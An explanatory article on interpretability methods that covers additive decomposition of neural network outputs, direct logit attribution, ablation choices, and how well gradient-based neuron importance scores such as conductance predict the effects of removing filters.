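# Splitting a neural network's output into neuron and channel contributions, and whether the largest contributors matter most

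## How a layer's output splits into a sum of contributions

An additive decomposition of a neural network writes one of its outputs as a sum of terms, one for each component. Most layers multiply their inputs by weights and add the products, so anyone who has the weights can easily list how much each component adds to the total. Each amount, with its sign, is that component's contribution. The list alone does not show which components the answer depends on, because that is determined by what the network would compute without them. Even so, researchers who want to know how a network arrives at an answer often sort the list by size and study the largest contributors, assuming that the answer depends on them.

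### Neurons, channels and logits

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into a list of numbers through a series of layers. In a dense layer, the simplest kind, each neuron (also called a hidden unit) multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the activations vary with the input.

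The last layer of a classifier produces a score, called a logit, for each class. The last layer of a language model produces a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits affect the prediction.

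In a dense layer, the total input to a neuron is $b + \sum_i w_i a_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the previous layer and $w_i$ is the weight on its connection. The contribution of neuron $i$ is $w_i a_i$, and the bias $b$ is not assigned to any neuron.

### Convolutional layers and pooled channels

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the picture and computes at every position how strongly the filter's pattern is present there. The output of one filter is a two-dimensional map of these values, called a feature map or channel. From the second layer on, the input is itself a stack of channels, and each filter has a separate slice of weights for every channel in the stack. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, which describes a visual tool for inspecting the image classifier InceptionV1, write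 the operation as a sum. With the bias they leave out put back in, output channel $j$ is

$$Y_j = b_j + \sum_i X_i * K^{(j)}_i ,$$

where $X_i$ is input channel $i$, $K^{(j)}_i$ is the slice of filter $j$ that applies to it, and $*$ stands for two-dimensional convolution. The term $X_i * K^{(j)}_i$ holds everything that channel $i$ puts into channel $j$.

That term is a whole map, but ranking channels requires a single number for each. Hohman and colleagues took the maximum of each map, reasoning that classification depends on how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear appears, not on how many places it appears in. They name the sum over all positions and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squares) as alternatives. The maximum of a sum, however, can differ from the sum of the maxima. If two channels each contribute a map that is zero except for a peak of 3, and the peaks are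 in different corners, the sum of the maps has a maximum of 3, not 6. The maximum also ranks a channel that strongly suppresses the output near the bottom, and the norm discards the sign. Only linear summaries, such as the sum over positions or the value at one fixed position, keep the decomposition exact.

The sum is at its most useful just before the output. Some image networks end in global average pooling, which reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to its average over all positions, followed by one dense layer that produces the class logits. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this structure for a method they called class activation mapping. Write $F_k$ for the pooled activation of channel $k$ and $w^c_k$ for its weight for class $c$. The logit is

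$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k F_k .$$

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the image classifiers AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet so that the last convolutional layer had 1,024 channels. They set the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. Each class logit is therefore a sum of 1,024 signed terms, one per channel. They grouped this sum by position instead, to get a heat map of the image regions that raise a class's score.

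The logit depends linearly on these pooled channels, so setting channel $k$ to zero lowers $S_c$ by exactly $w^c_k F_k$, and ranking channels by contribution also ranks them by their effect on that logit. Even here, the ranking may not match their effect on the prediction. A channel that adds 3 to the logits for both "hen" and "briard", a breed of dog, contributes a lot to each but doesn't affect which of the two is higher.

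### Feed-forward neurons and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, in which the sum extends across layers. For each token position, the network keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds its output to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and point out that it is unusual. ResNets, the image networks closest to transformers in design, also keep a running sum, but they apply non-linear functions to it along the way, so early terms don't reach the end unchanged.

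Two types of layer take turns adding to the stream. Attention layers carry information from one token position to another. Feed-forward layers, often called MLP layers, work on each position separately. A feed-forward layer first multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix, the up-projection, and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number. That gives the activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$ of its $m$ neurons. It then multiplies these by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the width of the stream. Multiplying a matrix by a list of activations is the same as adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one activation, so

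$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, v_i ,$$

where $v_i$ is the column of the down-projection that belongs to neuron $i$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read the layer as a kind of memory on the strength of this formula: a neuron's up-projection weights are a key that matches certain inputs, and $v_i$ is the value it returns. In the 16-layer language model they examined, each layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical input gave between 10 and 50 per cent of them a non-zero activation. So the sum usually runs over hundreds of live terms or more.

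Newer models often use gated layers, in which each number entering the down-projection is a product of two projections of $x$. The formula still applies because it starts from the numbers entering the down-projection, which are what "neurons" means here. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count neurons this way for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Li and Subramani (2026) do the same in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for models with between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

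The contribution of the vector $a_i v_i$ to the logit of a token $w$ is its dot product with $u_w$, that token's row of the output matrix (the unembedding). Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, split this contribution into two factors. The product $u_w \cdot v_i$ is a static score fixed by the weights, and the activation $a_i$ is a coefficient that changes with the input. A neuron with a large static score for "coffee" therefore contributes nothing to that token's logit on an input where its activation is zero. To find the most dominant neurons in a layer, Geva and colleagues used the size of the activation times the length of $v_i$, which does not depend on any particular token. A claim about "the top neurons" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities was used to rank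 them.

One step remains between the stream and the logits. Transformers normalize the final vector $z$ before the output matrix. In the common variant called RMSNorm, this means dividing $z$ by its root mean square $\sigma(z)$ and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain $g$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that the logits are a linear function of the layer outputs as long as one holds $\sigma$ at the value it took when the network ran. Taking the sum down to single neurons, the logit of token $w$ is

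$$\ell_w = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big( e + \sum_l A_l + \sum_{l,i} a_{l,i}\, v_{l,i} \Big) \cdot (g \odot u_w),$$

with $e$ the embedding, $A_l$ the output of attention layer $l$, $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and any biases left out. The share of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_{l,i}(w) = \frac{a_{l,i}}{\sigma}\; v_{l,i} \cdot (g \odot u_w).$$

Calculating contributions this way is called direct logit attribution. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) uses the same expression but first subtracts the average of all rows of the output matrix from $u_w$, so that raising every token's logit equally doesn't count as a contribution. Its ranking covers only feed-forward neurons and attention channels and omits the embedding's contribution, so the terms can each be exact and still not add up to the whole logit.

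### Where the sum stops predicting removals

A decomposition is complete when its terms add up to the output, or to the output's difference from some reference value. Completeness describes only one run of the network. *ACE* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, states as a theorem that each feed-forward neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons. This correctly describes how the contributions add up in one run, given that the derivation leaves out the final normalization and treats every activation as fixed. It does not describe what happens when neurons are removed, because the activations in later layers depend on what earlier neurons added.

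The neurons in a single feed-forward layer all take the same input and none feeds another, so zeroing some leaves the others unchanged. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) writes this removal as a mask of zeros and ones applied to the activations, and the layer's output loses exactly the terms that the mask deletes. The problem arises in later layers, because their input changes.

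If three neurons contribute +5, −4 and +1 to the total entering a ReLU, the total is 2 and so is the output. The table shows the result of setting each combination of terms to zero.

| Terms removed | Total entering the ReLU | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +5 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| −4 | 6 | 6 | +4 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| +5 and −4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| +5 and +1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
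| −4 and +1 | 5 | 5 | +3 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The +5 is the largest contribution and the −4 is the second largest, but removing the −4 changes the output by 4, while removing the +5 changes it by only 2. Without the +5 the sum is negative, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the output falls by less than 5.

The effects do not add up either. Removing the +5 and the −4 one at a time gives −2 and +4, which sum to +2, but removing them together gives −1. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines the interaction between two neurons as exactly this discrepancy,

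$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}),$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the effect of intervening on the set $S$. In the example it is −3 for the +5 and −4, +1 for the +5 and +1, and 0 for the −4 and +1, whose removal never pushes the total below zero. The same paper tests additivity in real language models by brute force. It picks 12 neurons, measures the effect of all 4,096 subsets, and checks how well the sums of single-neuron effects fit the results. Twelve is about as far as that goes in practice, because each further neuron doubles the number of subsets. One response to interactions is to average a component's effect over many combinations of the others, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

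Normalization breaks additivity in a less obvious way, because the scale $\sigma$ depends on every term in the stream. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalizing divides it by its length, 5, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result, 3/5 = 0.6. Suppose also that one component added (1.5, 2), half of the vector. If we hold the scale fixed at 5, that component contributes 1.5/5 = 0.3, half the logit. But removing it leaves (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so the logit is still 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

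*READ* (2026) reports the same effect in a video classifier. Crediting each term through the classifier's weights reproduces the logit exactly, but a term that only lengthens the residual stream gets credit even though it does not change the logit. The part of the weight direction that lies along the stream, to which the logit is insensitive, made up 32 to 44 per cent of that direction over the range of logits observed. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) concludes that, for transformers in general, the unrolled sum is exact but any one term's contribution to the logit cannot be separated from the rest.

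Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from holding the scale fixed in GPT-2 Small, whose normalization, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer), they computed direct logit attribution with the scale held fixed. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, let the normalization recompute, and recorded the true change in the logit of the correct token. Over 1,000 text sequences, the attribution differed from the true change by an average of 49 per cent of the true effect's typical size, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66. In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero. The experiment did not cover neurons, but a single neuron usually adds far less to the stream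 than a head does and should disturb the scale less, so the error for neurons may well be smaller.

### Direct and total effect

Most components of a transformer are followed by many layers, whose outputs depend on what the component added. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) writes the logits, normalization aside, as $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $a$ is the output of an attention head, $R(a)$ is everything that later layers compute with $a$ present, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The head affects the logits directly through the first term and indirectly through the second.

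McGrath and colleagues define total and direct effects formally, borrowing from the theory of causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when one sets the component to a new value and recomputes everything after it. The direct effect is the change when every other component instead keeps its original activation. If the new value is zero and the normalization scale stays fixed, the direct effect is the negative of the component's contribution under direct logit attribution. Baroni and colleagues let the final normalization recompute when they measure direct effects, so the term does not refer to the same quantity in every paper.

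Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects. A neuron at an earlier token position has a direct effect of exactly zero on the prediction at the current position, because only attention moves information between positions, but removing that neuron may still ruin the prediction. More generally, much of the effect of early layers on the output passes through later layers. A neuron's direct effect can also overstate its importance, because later layers may change what they compute and partly compensate when the neuron is removed, a behaviour known as self-repair.

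### What to put in place of a removed component

Removing a neuron from a trained network, or ablating it, means replacing its activation with another value, because the next layer still needs a number for that input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the usual choices. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input drawn at random, and the experimenter normally averages over many draws.

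The choice of ablation method can decide the result. If the neuron that contributed +5 in the earlier example does so on every input, zero ablation lowers the output by 2, to zero. Mean ablation and resampling change nothing, because the replacement value is also +5, so under these methods the largest term in the sum has no effect. Both results are correct, because a neuron that never varies acts as a bias. The output depends on it, but it cannot help the network tell one input from another. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) draws a similar distinction. Mean ablation keeps whatever a component adds on all inputs alike, while zero ablation removes that too and can push later layers into states that do not normally occur. In the paper's experiments, the reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation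 than under mean ablation.

A neuron's contribution can also be measured from its average activation instead of from zero. If a neuron with weight $w$ has activation $a$ now and $\bar a$ on average, this contribution is $w(a - \bar a)$, which is zero for a neuron whose activation is constant. With the average as the baseline, the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its value at the baseline. Integrated gradients, a widely used extension of contributions to non-linear networks, also has this property, called completeness. Some of the disagreement between rankings and ablations arises because a ranking based on contributions from zero uses a different baseline from an ablation that sets activations to their mean.

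Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert misleading information, so that later layers respond as they would to a different input or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. So on this task, most of the importance measured by the standard methods comes from the replacement value. Their components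 were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the percentages may differ for single neurons. The choice of replacement value also doesn't always change a study's findings. Li and Subramani ran their experiments with zeros, repeated them with means, and reached the same conclusions.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

Removing one component at a time misses effects that depend on combinations, so many studies remove or keep whole sets. Here, a set of components is necessary if removing all of it at once changes the prediction, and sufficient if the network still makes the prediction when every other component in the tested scope is removed. Keeping only eight neurons at one token position, while the network processes the rest of the text as usual, is a much weaker intervention than keeping only eight neurons in the whole network.

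In the ReLU example, a contribution's size is only loosely related to whether it is necessary or sufficient. Suppose the prediction is "yes" whenever the output is above zero. Removing the +5 changes the prediction to "no", so the +5 is necessary by itself. But removing both the +5 and the −4 leaves an output of 1 and the prediction "yes", so a larger set that contains a necessary one may not be necessary. The +5 is also sufficient by itself, and so is the +1, the smallest of the three terms, which gives an output of 1 when the other two are zero. Two sufficient sets commonly share no terms, and finding one small sufficient set doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

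Removing enough components of any kind damages a network, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani compare the set chosen by ranking with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, drawn from outside it. They define necessity as the accuracy left after removing the random set, minus the accuracy left after removing the chosen set, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. If the intact model scores 80 per cent, the model without the random set 70 and the model without the chosen set 30, necessity is (70 − 30)/80 = 0.5. A value near zero means that removing the chosen set reduces accuracy about as much as removing the random one.

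Here, "completeness" means that attributions conserve their total from layer to layer. Work on circuits, which are small sets of components that account for a behaviour, often uses the word for a property unrelated to sums. Arora and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model keeps its behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and complete if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour as thoroughly as ablating everything would. On their scales, a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Their paper also uses "completeness" with the meaning given above.

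The size of the gap in a trained network is an empirical question. The ReLU's input might rarely be near its corner, the normalization scale might barely move, and later layers might pass most terms along unchanged, in which case sorting by contribution would approximate the effect of removal well and take very little compute. Researchers can test this by ranking neurons or channels by what they add to an output, removing the top ones, and checking how closely the damage follows the ranking. The result can depend on which contribution they rank, which components they remove, what they replace them with, and whether they measure a logit, a probability or the prediction itself.

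## Inception filters scored by gradients and checked by removing them

With global average pooling, each channel of the last convolutional layer has an exact contribution, because a single weight links it to each logit. A filter in the middle of the network affects the logits through more convolutions and ReLUs, so no single weight describes its effect. Researchers usually use the gradient instead, which is the rate at which the output changes for small changes in the filter's activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared several such scores with the effect of removing filters from Inception, the image classifier also called GoogLeNet. Their own score, conductance, tracked the effects of removal fairly well, but a simpler score tracked them better.

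### Gradient times activation

Let $F$ be the output, for example the logit of one class, and $y_j$ the activation of neuron $j$ in a hidden layer. The simpler score is

$$\mathrm{GA}_j = y_j\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}.$$

If everything after the layer is linear, the gradient is a fixed weight and $y_j\,\partial F/\partial y_j$ is the exact contribution of $y_j$. Otherwise it is an estimate. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* while looking for filters they could delete to make a network faster. Setting $y_j$ to zero changes it by $-y_j$, so the output would fall by $y_j\,\partial F/\partial y_j$ if the gradient stayed constant throughout the change. They applied this to the training loss, averaged over the positions of each feature map, and took the absolute value. The method is fast because one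 backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every filter, while measuring removals directly takes a separate run for each.

The estimate goes wrong when the gradient changes between the current activation and zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with two small examples, both of which contain a misprint. In the first, the network computes $y = 2x$ and then $z = \max(y, 1)$, with input $x = 1$ and baseline $x = 0$. The paper describes $z$ as saturated at 1, meaning that raising $y$ further has no effect. But $\max(y,1)$ equals 2 at this input and is still rising. The function that saturates is $\min(y, 1)$. With that correction $y$ is 2, $z$ is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is 0, although setting $y$ to zero would take $z$ from 1 to 0. (With the printed function the score would be 2, for an output only 1 above its baseline value.)

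The second example is meant to show credit going to a unit with almost no effect. The unit passes on its input, $y = x$, and the next step computes $\max(y - 1, 0)$. The paper sets $x = 1 - \epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$ and gives the unit a score of $1 - \epsilon$, but the ReLU is off at that input, so the gradient and the score are both zero. The problem appears just above the threshold. At $x = 1.01$ the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so the unit scores 1.01, although removing it lowers the output by only 0.01. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had already described this case, with a threshold of 10, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. They point out that the bias receives a score of −10, which almost cancels the unit's. The scores therefore add up to the output, but a ranking of neurons leaves the bias out.

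### Integrated gradients and conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with both problems by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. They choose a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input $x$. The integrated gradient of input feature $i$, for example one pixel, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

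These scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, because integrating a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral well enough.

Conductance extends this to a hidden layer. A pixel affects the output by way of the hidden neurons, and the conductance of neuron $j$ is the part of all the pixels' integrated gradients that passes through it:

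$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

with both gradients taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. For a filter, one adds up the conductances of its neurons at every position. Suppose that every route from the input to the output runs through the layer. The chain rule then gives $\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$, and summing over the layer gives

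$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

So conductance is complete. In the corrected saturation example, $y$ runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 until $y$ reaches 1 and 0 after that, so the conductance is 1, the full change in $z$. In the threshold example, the gradient is 0 until $y$ reaches 1 and then 1 for the last 0.01, so the conductance is 0.01. Both figures match the effect of removal, but each of these layers has only one neuron, so moving that neuron from its baseline to its actual value reverses its removal.

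With several neurons, completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output, 1, to the first input and nothing to the second, while Shapley values assign half to each. Setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so an input can score zero even when the output depends on it entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated and repaired it by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the function never decreases from baseline to input. Many paths still satisfy the axioms. *Local Additive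 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with gradient times activation, with the activation alone, and with internal influence, which Leino and colleagues introduced in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). In the form tested, internal influence is the average gradient along the path,

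$$\mathrm{Inf}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,d\alpha ,$$

without any factor for how much the neuron's activation changes. This can produce the wrong sign. If a unit computes $y = -x$ and the output is $y$, then moving $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the internal influence is +1. The activation alone is never negative after a ReLU, so it cannot separate neurons that raise a logit from neurons that lower it.

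### The removal test

The test used 100 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the logit of the class that the network ranked first and computed the conductance of all 5,484 filters in nine layers. They removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time, by setting each filter's bias to minus infinity so that its ReLU always gives zero. The drop in the logit was that filter's ablation score. They calculated the Pearson correlation between conductance and ablation score, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

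They ran a similar comparison on a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The network has one convolutional layer with 256 filters, followed by a layer of ten neurons and the output. The table gives both sets of correlations.

| Score | Correlation with removal, Inception | Correlation with removal, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
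| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation barely predicts the effect of removal in either network. Internal influence is worse in the sentiment network, where removing the filters with higher scores tends to lower the output less. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the missing factors, one of which is mostly negative in that network.

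Gradient times activation comes first in both columns. They had expected this and regard it as an artefact, because removing one filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. A formula from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, makes the similarity precise. They state it for input features, but it holds for hidden neurons as well:

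$$F(y) - F(y \text{ with } y_j = 0) = y_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\Big|_{\,y_j \to \alpha y_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The effect of removing a single neuron is therefore its activation times the average gradient as that neuron moves between zero and its actual value, with the rest of the layer fixed. Gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the actual value. Setting one filter among hundreds to zero probably doesn't change the gradient much, so this single gradient is a good estimate of the average. Conductance uses gradients from much darker versions of the image, where every other neuron's activation is different too. The baselines may also matter, because removal and gradient times activation both use zero, while conductance uses the filter's activation on a black image.

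Calling the result an artefact seems a little generous to conductance, because gradient times activation better predicted the effect of removing a single filter and took much less computation. The argument for conductance has to rest on effects that single removals miss, and such effects exist. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Gradient times activation is zero for each input, which matches the single removals. Integrated gradients give each input 0.5, and these add up to the effect of removing both.

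When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed high-conductance filters together, they needed to remove 3.7 on average to change the network's prediction. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the most any image needed was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. So a very small set of filters, well under 0.1 per cent of the total, is usually necessary for the prediction, and conductance can be used to find one. But they report no such figure for randomly chosen filters or for gradient times activation, the only competing method that had outperformed conductance. Predictions are also fairly easy to change in ImageNet, because it includes many similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and a modest drop in one class's logit can let a similar class overtake it.

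The choice of filters also limits what the correlations show. For conductance, the test covered ten filters per image, all from the top of the ranking. The result shows that conductance orders these filters reasonably well, but not how many filters with low conductance would have a large effect if removed, because the test excluded them. With only ten points per image, one filter with much larger values than the rest can also largely determine the correlation. For the other scores, the paper's only description of the method is "repeated this process", so it is unclear whether each score picked its own ten filters. If it did, the four correlations describe different sets of filters.

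Lundstrom and colleagues later ran some of the missing controls on ResNet-152, another ImageNet classifier. They ranked units by their average conductance over the training images, then set them to zero in ranked order and measured accuracy on test images. In a convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the highest-ranked units first. Removing the lowest-ranked first generally preserved accuracy better than removing units at random. In the dense layer second from the end, the order hardly mattered. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the network has 1,000 classes to tell apart. When they averaged conductance over pictures of lemons alone, accuracy on lemons fell quickly in both layers as they removed the top units first. Averaging over all classes had apparently obscured units that matter a great deal to one class.

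However, conductance does not find the most damaging set of filters. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3, a later version of the network, to chance by removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values. They had to remove about twice as many when they chose filters by conductance. Shapley values account for combinations of filters, so one would expect them to work well for choosing filters to remove together.

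### Selecting filters for a new classifier

A second experiment by Dhamdhere and colleagues favoured conductance more clearly. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two picked at random. For each class they took about 50 images, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They added up each filter's score over a class's training images and picked the filters with the highest totals for any of the five classes. They then trained a linear classifier to identify an image's class using only those filters. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy over all four sets.

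| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |

Conductance leads at every filter count, by about 12 points with 5 filters and 3 points with 20. Among the individual results printed in the paper, it loses only once, when internal influence beats it by about one test image using 15 filters on water vessels.

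However, the experiment trains a new classifier on the filters' activations, so it measures how much those filters reveal about the class, not how much Inception depends on them. A filter could respond to every meerkat and have almost no effect on the "meerkat" logit. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) left the removal test out of the main text and kept feature selection as the quantitative evidence. They added a task in which a network sorts questions into five types by the kind of answer they call for. Conductance again did best, with 86.58 per cent against 73.16 for gradient times activation when the classifier used five filters. With twenty filters, all four scoring methods gave between 91 and 94 per cent.

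### A faster formula and a comparison with DeepLIFT

Dhamdhere and colleagues had stopped at 100 images in the removal test because their way of computing conductance was slow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, each pixel changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, neuron $j$ therefore changes at the rate

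$$\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Moving the sum over pixels inside the integral in the definition of conductance makes exactly this expression appear, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conductance is the same as integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path that the activations follow as the image goes from black to full brightness. It can be approximated by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step and adding up the results. Each step takes one ordinary backward pass for the whole layer. This method gives only a neuron's total, without the breakdown by pixel in the original formula.

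The path through the hidden layer is usually curved, and replacing it with a straight line gives different scores. The 2019 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* has an example with two inputs that go from 0 to 1, hidden units $y_1 = x_1^2$ and $y_2 = x_2$, and output $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$. The output is just $x_1 x_2$, so integrated gradients give each input a half. Conductance also gives each hidden unit a half. Integrating along a straight line in the hidden layer gives $1/3$ to $y_1$ and $2/3$ to $y_2$, even though each unit depends on only one input. (The paper prints $2/3$ for $y_1$, having lost a factor of one half, but its conclusion that the scores disagree still holds.)

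Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje also compared conductance with DeepLIFT, the method from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje. DeepLIFT measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the actual input and a reference input. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient at each non-linear function with the difference in output divided by the difference in input. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios back through the layers, as backpropagation does with gradients, so it needs no integral. In the corrected saturation example, $y$ differs from its reference by 2 and $z$ by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, the same as the conductance. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale usually approximates integrated gradients well, although the scores no longer add up to the change in output when a network multiplies activations together. A second rule, RevealCancel,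 treats positive and negative differences separately to handle cases like $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where Rescale assigns the whole score to one input.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways, whereas integrated gradients never does. This objection matters less for hidden neurons, because ranking them already means studying one particular implementation, but it still applies to the layers above those neurons.

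The comparison used a classifier of handwritten digits, with an all-black image as the reference. In each of two convolutional layers, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje took the 10 per cent of neurons whose activations differed most from their reference values and set them all to those values at once. They measured the change in the top logit relative to the average logit, and compared it with the change predicted by summing the neurons' scores. The errors below are the average absolute differences between the measured and predicted changes.

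| Score | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| DeepLIFT, both rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |

This design avoids two weaknesses of the Inception test, because none of the competing scores chose the neurons and removal used the same baseline as the scores. DeepLIFT with both rules did best, clearly so in the second layer, and took a small fraction of the time conductance took, though better batching would have made conductance faster. Using 100 steps instead of 10 did not reduce conductance's error. Completeness guarantees that conductances predict the effect of resetting the whole layer, but when only a tenth of the layer was reset, they did no better than a single gradient times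 the difference from the reference. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn that this tie may not hold elsewhere, because a single gradient fails wherever the network saturates.

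## Convolutional filters removed alone and in groups

The tests on Inception measured what a filter adds to one logit on one image. To measure how much a filter matters to the whole network, researchers often remove it and check accuracy or loss over thousands of images. The result depends on which images they count and which other filters they have also removed. Both effects appear in a dispute over filters that respond mainly to one class.

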